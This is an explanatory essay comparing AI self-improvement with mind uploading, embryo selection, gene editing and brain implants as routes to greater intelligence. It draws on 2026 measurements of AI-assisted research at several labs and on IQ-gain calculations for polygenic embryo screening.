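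Hanson relied on Drexler for some of the details. He calculated that an upload using molecular computers could have a human-shaped body 7 millimeters tall and live about 260 times as fast as we do. The heat of its brain would make it glow.

The economic argument applies to any worker that exists as software, including AI. The argument about timing has held up much less well, because it assumed that human-level AI would be hard, and AI has advanced much further than uploading. Hanson expected there to be "big money" in creating uploads because nothing else could do their work. A company that can rent an AI to draft contracts has little reason to pay to scan a lawyer's brain. Funding for uploading may therefore have to come from medicine, basic research or people who want to outlive their bodies.

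### What the fly models can do

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks toward food, cleans itself and eats. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system, in which an existing brain model and a simulated body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The model has about 140,000 neurons, each a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A few output neurons control things like speed and turning, but separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs.

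This setup makes it hard to tell how much the brain contributes. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them, and the fly walked too. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agrees that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy." Even supporters of brain emulation objected to the claim. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an upload has to carry a particular individual's memories and is otherwise just a generic model.

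Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, have since run a much better test of what wiring can do. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, they built a network of 172,433 neurons from the map of one female fly and connected it to a virtual body through fixed rules, with no training. The virtual fly had to find 32 sources of odor in nine arenas with obstacles, and it reached 95 percent of them. When the researchers shuffled the wiring, giving each neuron different partners but the same number of connections, the fly reached only 18 percent. A random walk would have reached about 7 percent. The details of the wiring clearly matter, which Eon's video could not show.

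The result still falls well short of an upload. One of the fixed rules worked out which side the odor was coming from, so the network determined mainly whether the fly should approach or avoid it. The wiring map also lacked information that a living fly uses:

- The neuron that triggers an emergency takeoff could not activate the motor neuron it normally drives. In real flies the two are also joined by an electrical connection, which the map does not record. The pathway worked once the researchers added one by hand.
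- An odor set off 68 percent of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly.
- A punishment signal made the virtual fly avoid an odor even if the odor had been absent during the punishment. It learned the right association only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of connection to 15 percent.

Neither team tested whether its model remembered anything the original fly had learned, which would be the most important test for someone who hopes to survive as an upload.

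### From a fly to a human brain

Google researchers and their partners published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026, after a decade of work. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In mammals, researchers have mapped only tiny samples. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick cited mapping the exact wiring of a cubic millimeter of brain and recording the firing of all its neurons as an example of the impossible. Princeton University (2025) announced a complete wiring diagram of a piece of mouse brain, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people are still checking a small fraction of its neurons. ScienceBlog's *Harvard and Google Collaborate to Create Largest 3D Map of Human Brain* describes a human sample of the same size, whose data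 take up 1,400 terabytes. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Largest wiring map | Share mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system | All |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, with 523 million connections | About 0.2 percent |
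| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, with 150 million connections | About 0.00007 percent |

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. That may be optimistic for humans, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of larval zebrafish and take more work to trace.

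Until recently, most of the cost of mapping a connectome came from people checking the software's work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has since made checking about as cheap as imaging, so AI is already helping uploading catch up.

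Imaging would still take enormous effort. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a figure of 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain, or 20 electron microscopes running for four years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so at the same rate 10,000 microscopes would need about 19 years, though faster methods are in development. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

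Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers have simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, including the flow of electrical charge within individual cells. The simulation could not copy any particular mouse's cortex, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole one. It shows that computers can handle a model of that size, but researchers still lack the necessary data about real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

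The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away." A superintelligence might achieve it much sooner, but then uploads would not be the first superhuman minds.

### A computer or an enhanced human?

An upload is hard to place in Vinge's contrast between AI and intelligence amplification, because it is entirely software but has a human's memories, habits and desires. It is closer to AI in that its owner can copy it, back it up or run it on faster hardware. However, Chalmers doubted that people could easily extend uploading to produce ever more intelligent minds.

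An upload starts out with human values, which many transhumanists would find reassuring, but Hanson expected values to evolve quickly once copies could multiply. Uploads who wanted many copies and would accept a hard or short life would soon outnumber the rest. The descendants of uploaded people might therefore end up with values very different from those of the first volunteers.

People who keep their biological brains might see little difference between uploads and AI. A lawyer who loses her job to a thousand copies of a colleague is no better off than one who loses it to a program. For the colleague, uploading is an enhancement only if she survives it. Kurzweil defended merging with machines by arguing that the brain could be replaced gradually, but current scanning methods destroy the brain, so she cannot rely on that defense. She could still wake up with a faster mind and a backup if,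 as Kurzweil believes, a person is a pattern. Otherwise, she dies and leaves behind software that wrongly believes it is her.

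## Whether AI improves itself faster than people can be improved

An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop in which each improvement helps produce the next, and the routes differ greatly in how long one round takes. In AI, a round begins when a model helps researchers design, program and test its successor, and ends when the successor takes over that work. With genetic enhancement, parents choose or edit the genes of a child, who must grow up and become a good enough geneticist to find better edits. A person with a brain implant would have to use it to design a better implant, which a surgeon would have to fit.

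| Route | What has to happen before the next round | Rough length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Developers train and test a new model | Months |
| Networks | New software spreads, and people change how they work | Months for the software, often years for the people |
| Brain implants | Engineers build a new device and doctors test it in patients | Years |
| Gene edits in adults | The person waits to see whether the edit improved their thinking | Unknown, but proper trials would take decades |
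| Gene changes in children | An enhanced child grows up and trains | About 25 years |
| Uploading | Someone makes a first working copy | No first round yet, but later ones might be as fast as AI's |

The figure for AI is the easiest to check. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April. Companies develop several models at once, so the gap between releases understates how long each one takes, and half a year is a more cautious estimate. Neuralink, by contrast, has existed since 2016 and is still recruiting patients for its trials. Its engineers can update the software around an implant without surgery, but that part of the system improves at the same pace as other software.

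The 25-year delay for biology applies only to improvements made by enhanced people, who must first grow up. Ordinary scientists can improve the techniques every year, so children born in 2050 might get much better edits than children born in 2030, even without any help from enhanced people. Some researchers also hope to breed several generations of cells in the laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. But in both cases existing minds make the improvements, and a growing share of those minds are AIs.

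### Fifty cycles against one generation

Suppose that on every route each cycle adds 10 percent to the ability that matters here, which is skill at making the next improvement. In 25 years:

- Genetic enhancement completes one cycle and adds 10 percent.
- Implants, if a cycle takes five years, complete five cycles and add 61 percent.
- AI, if a cycle takes half a year, completes fifty cycles. The gains compound, so ability grows to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 times its starting level.

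The 10 percent figure is arbitrary, but genetic enhancement would match AI only if the rates were very different. Either AI would have to improve by only 0.2 percent every half-year, which adds up to 10 percent in 25 years, or a single generation of genetic change would have to multiply ability 117 times.

The result depends much more on the assumption that the gains do not shrink. If each gain is 5 percent smaller than the one before (10 percent, then 9.5, then about 9), fifty cycles multiply ability about six times instead of 117. If each gain is half the one before, AI's total gain never exceeds the 21 percent mentioned earlier. That would still be more than the gain of a generation that improved by 10 percent, but less than that of one that improved by 30.

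The example also treats ability as a single number and assumes that the AI does the improving. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Models got better because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips, and progress would have been about as fast if no model had contributed to its successor. Showing that a feedback loop exists therefore requires measuring how much of the research AI is doing, because rapid progress alone is not enough evidence.

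### How much AI research AI can do

The most detailed figures from inside a company come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which examines how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents and how often the agents succeed. When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

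The average combines tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Because these were real tasks, the figures are more relevant than test scores. However, researchers choose what to delegate, and they probably gave the agents harder work in October than in March, in which case the agents improved more than the change in their success rate suggests.

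Use of the agents is growing much faster than their success rate. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure counts only how long the agents run. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

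Ramez Naam, a futurist who has written a book on biological enhancement, thinks this sort of data should lower people's expectations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete 80 percent of the time. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from the benchmark of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, gives 26.7 hours. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

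Naam is right that benchmarks are no substitute for research, but the 80 percent standard may be stricter than a laboratory needs. If checking an answer takes ten minutes and finding it takes three hours, an agent that fails half the time is still very useful. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be more advanced.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and an AI that only writes code leaves that to them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill separately from coding:

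1. The model under test reads a research problem and describes an experiment in words.
2. A second AI, the same one for every contestant, writes the code and runs it on a single high-end chip.
3. The model reads the results and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

The eight problems included selecting training data and making models resist misuse. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding AI, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The score is the amount of computing that attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the amount the model needed.

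Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The score among leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 with a human expert.

Other results from the same study are less dramatic. Judged only by the quality of the final answer, regardless of how much computing a model used, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach good answers much sooner, but the answers themselves are not improving at the same pace. Unlike the best humans, the models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, so that the two models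 they tested had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The models' efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of this.

None of the 540 final model answers examined in the study contained a part that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' answers. The result therefore does not show that AI can only recombine what people have invented. Most of the experts combined known methods, and 8 percent of their answers changed one substantially. Problems of this size probably offer little opportunity for invention. The study also did not test the ability to choose which problems are worth solving, because the researchers gave the models their problems.

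### Whether the research has sped up

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, meaning the whole process that leads to a better model. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

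In an interview published on November 29, however, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported. The pace of progress could still be steady if progress is getting harder and the company now needs AI's help just to keep up. Something may also have changed in the weeks between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements.

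The best evidence for a speed-up comes from a different company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of that increase.

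That estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about data they can't see. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose how much the company had removed.

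METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why these findings can all be true

Each of these studies measured something different:

| Source | What it measured | Main result |
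|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How often agents finish tasks that researchers give them | 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, twice the rate in March |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | How efficiently a model chooses experiments on small problems | 2.3 times the best human expert |
| Google | How fast the company's models are improving overall | No significant acceleration |
| METR | The same for Anthropic, with an estimate of AI's share | About twice the earlier pace, most of it due to AI |

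Greatly speeding up one part of a job can make little difference to the whole. If AI agents did half the work of a project instantly, and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast. If they did 20 percent of the work, it would finish 1.25 times as fast, and a company could easily mistake that for ordinary variation.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, warns that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher could get done, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Even doubling what each researcher can do might not double the company's pace, because researchers share a limited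 supply of chips.

Google's result and METR's are the hardest pair to reconcile, because both concern overall progress. But they describe different companies, with different models and indexes. They could also be closer than they look. If Anthropic's true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, it would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

Another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure," so a finding from October may be out of date by the time anyone has checked it.

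### What a closed loop would require

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." A practical test would be whether, without the researchers' help, the next model would still arrive no later and be no worse than it would have been with it. People could keep the power to stop the process without slowing it down, as long as no step had to wait for their approval.

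AI systems would fail this test today. People still choose what to work on, divide up the chips, judge whether a result is real and decide when to start an expensive training run. They also catch the agents' mistakes, which is important because failures compound over a long project. If a project needed ten tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success, and nobody caught the failures, its chance of success would be about 1 in 2,400. Agents can check their own work and try again, so the real odds are better, but building a frontier model takes far more than ten such tasks.

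AI may close the remaining gap in ability sooner than the size of the gap suggests. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprints a joint statement, signed by leading figures at several AI companies, that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts a closed loop less than a year away. People at these companies know more than outsiders do, but they also have commercial reasons to sound confident. If a few tasks remain hard to automate, they could hold up the whole process, since people doing just 10 percent of the work at the old speed would limit the overall speedup to tenfold.

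AI can improve faster than humans can be enhanced even if people still do most of the work of improving it. A half-year cycle is one-fiftieth as long as a human generation. People only have to remain willing to build models that are better at AI research than the last ones.

### If chips and experiments are the limit

In 1998, Max More objected that fast minds would still have to wait for experiments. That objection is now mainly about chips, because testing most ideas in AI takes a lot of them. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources. He estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving itself would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026) describes other possible limits listed by researchers at Google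 DeepMind: useful data may run out, experiments in the physical world take time, and AI may struggle to discover truly new concepts.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results offer a partial answer. A researcher who needs half as much computing time to reach a result is, in effect, using a chip twice as fast. Better judgment about what to run therefore becomes more valuable when chips are scarce. Models may also learn to skip experiments by predicting how they will turn out. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict 1,173 results, the best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

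It isn't clear that this would work at full scale. Their problems ran on one chip and took minutes to score, whereas a leading company has to find out whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a huge one, and may have to train the huge one to be certain. More careful thinking by an AI also takes chip time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

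These limits are a better argument against a sudden explosion than for enhanced humans. An enhanced person doing AI research would need the same chips, and one doing genetic research would depend on trials in living people, which are among the slowest experiments. If shortages stretched AI's improvement cycle from half a year to five years, but each cycle still added 10 percent, AI would gain 61 percent in 25 years. One enhanced generation would take that long to grow up and add its own 10 percent.

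## How far genes and implants can raise human intelligence

The comparison between AI and enhanced people used an arbitrary gain of 10 percent per generation. Research on embryo selection gives a better idea of what one generation could gain, although researchers express the gain in IQ points, which do not convert into percentages of ability. Test makers set the average IQ at 100, and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of it.

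### Choosing the best of ten embryos

No single common gene makes much difference to intelligence, so embryo selection relies on polygenic scores. To build one, researchers compare the DNA and test results of very many people, estimate the small effect of each variant and add the effects together. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* reports that these scores can combine millions of variants and explain up to 18 percent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes.

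Technicians read the DNA of a few cells from each IVF embryo, software calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo the clinic will transfer to the womb.

The expected gain, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is:

Gain = (expected best of n draws) × (spread among sibling embryos) × (accuracy of the score)

The first term depends only on the number of embryos. The highest of ten values drawn from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. For IQ in the whole population it is 15 points.)

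For the second term, Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Embryos from one couple vary less than the population because they share parents and because genes account for only part of the differences in IQ. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, and siblings have half the genetic variance of the population, a quarter of the variance is left to select from, which halves the standard deviation from 15 points to 7.5.

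The third term is the correlation between an embryo's score and its true genetic potential, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. With perfect prediction, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the gain is 4.6 points.

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain at an accuracy of 0.4 |
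|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 9.7 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain in intelligence. Doubling the gain from ten embryos takes about a thousand, and even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple. Better genetic scores are therefore the more promising way to increase the gain.

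### How accurate the scores are

Most studies report how much of the variation in IQ a score explains. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, a perfect score would explain 50 percent. Dividing the reported share by 50 percent and taking the square root therefore gives the accuracy for the formula. For instance, a score that explains 8 percent has an accuracy of 0.4.

A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, reported that the best polygenic score at the time explained 4.9 percent of the variation in intelligence. Using a large study of siblings, it estimated that even an ideal score of this kind could explain only 14 percent, and that selecting the best of ten embryos would then yield about 6 IQ points. For comparison, it noted that a person's result changes by an average of 8 points when they retake a test within 30 days. Gwern's *Embryo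 Selection For Intelligence* had earlier calculated a higher upper bound of 9 points, assuming that common variants explain at least 33 percent of the variation.

Genetic scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that a score for years of education explains about 15 percent of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings. Among strangers, the score also partly reflects the advantages of growing up in a better-off family. That information doesn't help someone choose between embryos, since they would all grow up in the same home.

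The best evidence that a score for intelligence can avoid this problem comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 in the United States. The score kept about 88 percent of its strength within families. In the British sample, its within-family effect corresponds to a gain of about 6 points from choosing the best of ten. But the British test had only 13 questions, and the large random error in such a short test hides part of the effect of genes. Correcting for this error raised the within-family correlation with general ability to about 0.45, which corresponds to about 7 points.

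The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability, not their luck on a short test. It also accounts for much of the gap between the companies and their critics. If the tests behind the 14 percent ceiling were just as noisy, the same correction would raise the ceiling to about 23 percent, or nearly 8 points. But outsiders can't check the new score directly, because its authors withheld the details to protect a commercial product. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The authors repeated their main tests with a score built from public data and got similar results. The new score was also only 66 percent as strong among African Americans, because it relies on data from people of European ancestry.

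Two companies sell predictions of this kind. Nucleus Genomics started selling its service in June 2025 for $5,999, according to *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, a critical opinion piece in Scientific American. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight entered the market later that year with a claimed gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, and that it called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable.

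Nucleus announced new models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the company's headline figure of 14.3 IQ points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the best embryo over an average one is half that, about 7.2 points. This matches the formula's result if, as Nucleus says, its score explains about 19 percent of the differences within families.

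| Estimate | Share of IQ differences explained | Accuracy in the formula | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older score, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 4.9 percent | 0.31 | About 4 points |
| Ceiling, in the same essay | 14 percent | 0.53 | About 6 points |
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction*, British test as taken | 13 percent | 0.50 | About 6 points |
| The same score, corrected for test error | 20 percent | 0.64 | About 7 points |
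| Nucleus | 19 percent | 0.62 | About 7 points |
| Gwern's upper bound | 33 percent | 0.81 | About 9 points |

An average gain of 7 points is a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. If Nucleus's score is as good as the company claims, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertisements for the industry, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening as a medical service. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* describes work by researchers who called the predictions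 "extremely uncertain" and the likely benefit perhaps a few IQ points. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions.

All of these gains are calculations. The companies checked their scores on adult siblings, and nobody has followed children born after selection for intelligence. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* also cites an analysis of British data in which genetic variants associated with higher ability in parents who carried them tended to be associated with lower ability in children who did not inherit them. The researchers could not fully explain this. Comparing siblings removes most of the problem for the next generation but does not show what would happen to the grandchildren.

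If the 7 points are real, they would matter more at the top of the range than in the middle. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher. If average parents all gained 7 points for their children, about 1 in 170 of those children would. That would be four times as many, but still not the step beyond the existing human range that Yudkowsky was looking for. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years.

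### Breeding several generations in the laboratory

Selection among one couple's embryos can only use the variants that the couple happen to carry. Iterated embryo selection would get around this by breeding several generations of embryos before anyone is born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing the current version in 2009. It would work like this:

1. Scientists create embryos from several unrelated donors and select the ones with the highest scores.
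2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine eggs from one line with sperm from another, then select the best of the new embryos.
4. They repeat the process as often as they like, and a clinic finally transfers one embryo to a womb.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls iterated embryo selection "in vitro eugenics" in an abstract reprinted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*. He suggests scientists might also use it to study inherited disorders.

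If every round of embryo selection added 7 IQ points, five rounds would add 35, and an average child would score as high as the top 1 percent do today. Ten rounds would add 70 and produce children at or beyond the limit of IQ tests. The true gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The genetic scores used to choose embryos would also become less reliable, because they are based on data from living people, and after several rounds the embryos would have combinations of variants that no living person has.

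The second step of iterated selection, making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, is not yet possible in humans. According to the EA Forum, this is the main technical obstacle. Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan produced healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016, but human eggs take much longer to mature and the standard of safety is far higher. Mistakes in copying or chemically marking the DNA could also build up over many rounds, and researchers might not discover the effects until a child was several years old.

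Parents may also not want an embryo produced by five rounds of crossing unrelated lines. It would have 32 genetic ancestors in the first generation, so any one couple would have contributed about a sixteenth of its DNA. Stock expected ordinary parents to create the demand for enhancement, and most of them presumably want children more closely related to them.

The strongest version of the biological route uses eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could enable "very large changes." Most of the other methods offer a small gain in each generation. Using stem cells could deliver several generations' gains at once, although the children would still have to grow up.

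### Editing genes

Gene editing would let scientists write a desired variant into an embryo without waiting for it to occur by chance, but many variants affect intelligence. Suppose 10,000 equally common variants, all with the same effect, accounted for half of the differences in IQ. Each changed copy would add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would require about a hundred correct changes. Some real variants have larger effects, and targeting those would reduce the number of changes needed. But He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the first babies born from edited embryos, had tried to change only one gene.

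Unlike selection, editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. A polygenic score often includes a variant that has no effect itself but sits near one that does. This hardly matters in selection, because an embryo usually inherits both together. But editing the variant that has no effect gains nothing and still risks damaging the DNA.

Even Herasight, which would profit from optimism about reproductive genetics, expects most gains for now to come from selecting embryos rather than editing them. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, the company's Jonathan Anomaly says that multiplex editing, which changes many places in the genome at once, "may be quite a few years away." Pearce's plan for adults to edit their own genes is harder still, because the editing tools would have to reach billions of neurons in an adult brain,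 whereas an embryo begins as one cell. Many of the variants may also have their effect while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would be too late.

Nobody knows how far biology could raise intelligence if these problems were solved. In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person carries the worse version of about half of them, and correcting all of those would add 1,500 IQ points. That total is meaningless as an IQ score, because small effects can't keep adding up forever, but it does show that a shortage of useful variants is unlikely to be the first limit. The brain's size, energy use and slow signals seem more likely to be.

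### What implants can do now

Implants could in principle help transhumanists who are alive today, because they don't require waiting for a new generation to grow up. In 1993, Vinge estimated speeds for two kinds of connection, 100 bits per second for stroke patients and a million through the optic nerve. He thought the slower one might not require surgeons to choose the neurons precisely, because patients could learn to use whatever connection they got. But he thought adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be "vastly more intractable." The electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, he thought, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

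Patients have since benefited from connections slower than Vinge had in mind. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite an implant from 2021 that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters per minute, or about 1.5 bits per second. Another, in 2023, decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same method. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that correctly decoded more than 97 percent of the words a paralyzed man intended, though he used it at only about 32 words per minute. That year Neuralink reported that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second in a cursor test on which its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

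Devices that don't require surgery are much slower than implants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, from April 2026, tested one that people wear on the head.

| Method | Approximate rate, in bits per second |
|---|---|
| Expert typist | 10 |
| Clear speech to an audience | 13 |
| Mouse, in the 2026 comparison | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Brainfingers, worn on the head | 0.3 to 0.5 |
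| Implant, handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Implant, speech (2023) | 5 |
| Implant, cursor (Neuralink, 2024) | 8 |

The rates for text and for pointing come from different formulas, so small differences between them mean little. But every rate in the table is far below 100 bits per second, which Vinge treated as a low rate that would help disabled people. Healthy people produce far less than that with their hands or voices.

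### The limit of about 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister think this is a limit on human beings, whatever device they use. Their measure counts only choices that affect the outcome of a task. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

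Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder studied one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second for looking and memorizing alone. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second. While the senses take in about a billion bits per second, the brain discards nearly all of it.

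Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, who has complained that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers, would communicate through a brain implant at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that he "could just use a telephone" instead. They call the feeling of having far more to express than the mouth can manage the "Musk illusion." They attribute it to people mistaking the ability to think any of about a thousand things in the next second for thinking all of them at once.

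The exact figure is uncertain. Their own survey puts speech at 13 bits per second by one method and 39 by another, and recognizing objects at 30 to 50. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, uses a limit of less than 50 bits per second across many tasks. If the true limit is 50, an ideal interface could be several times as fast as typing. That would be useful, but far short of the millionfold gain Kurzweil predicts.

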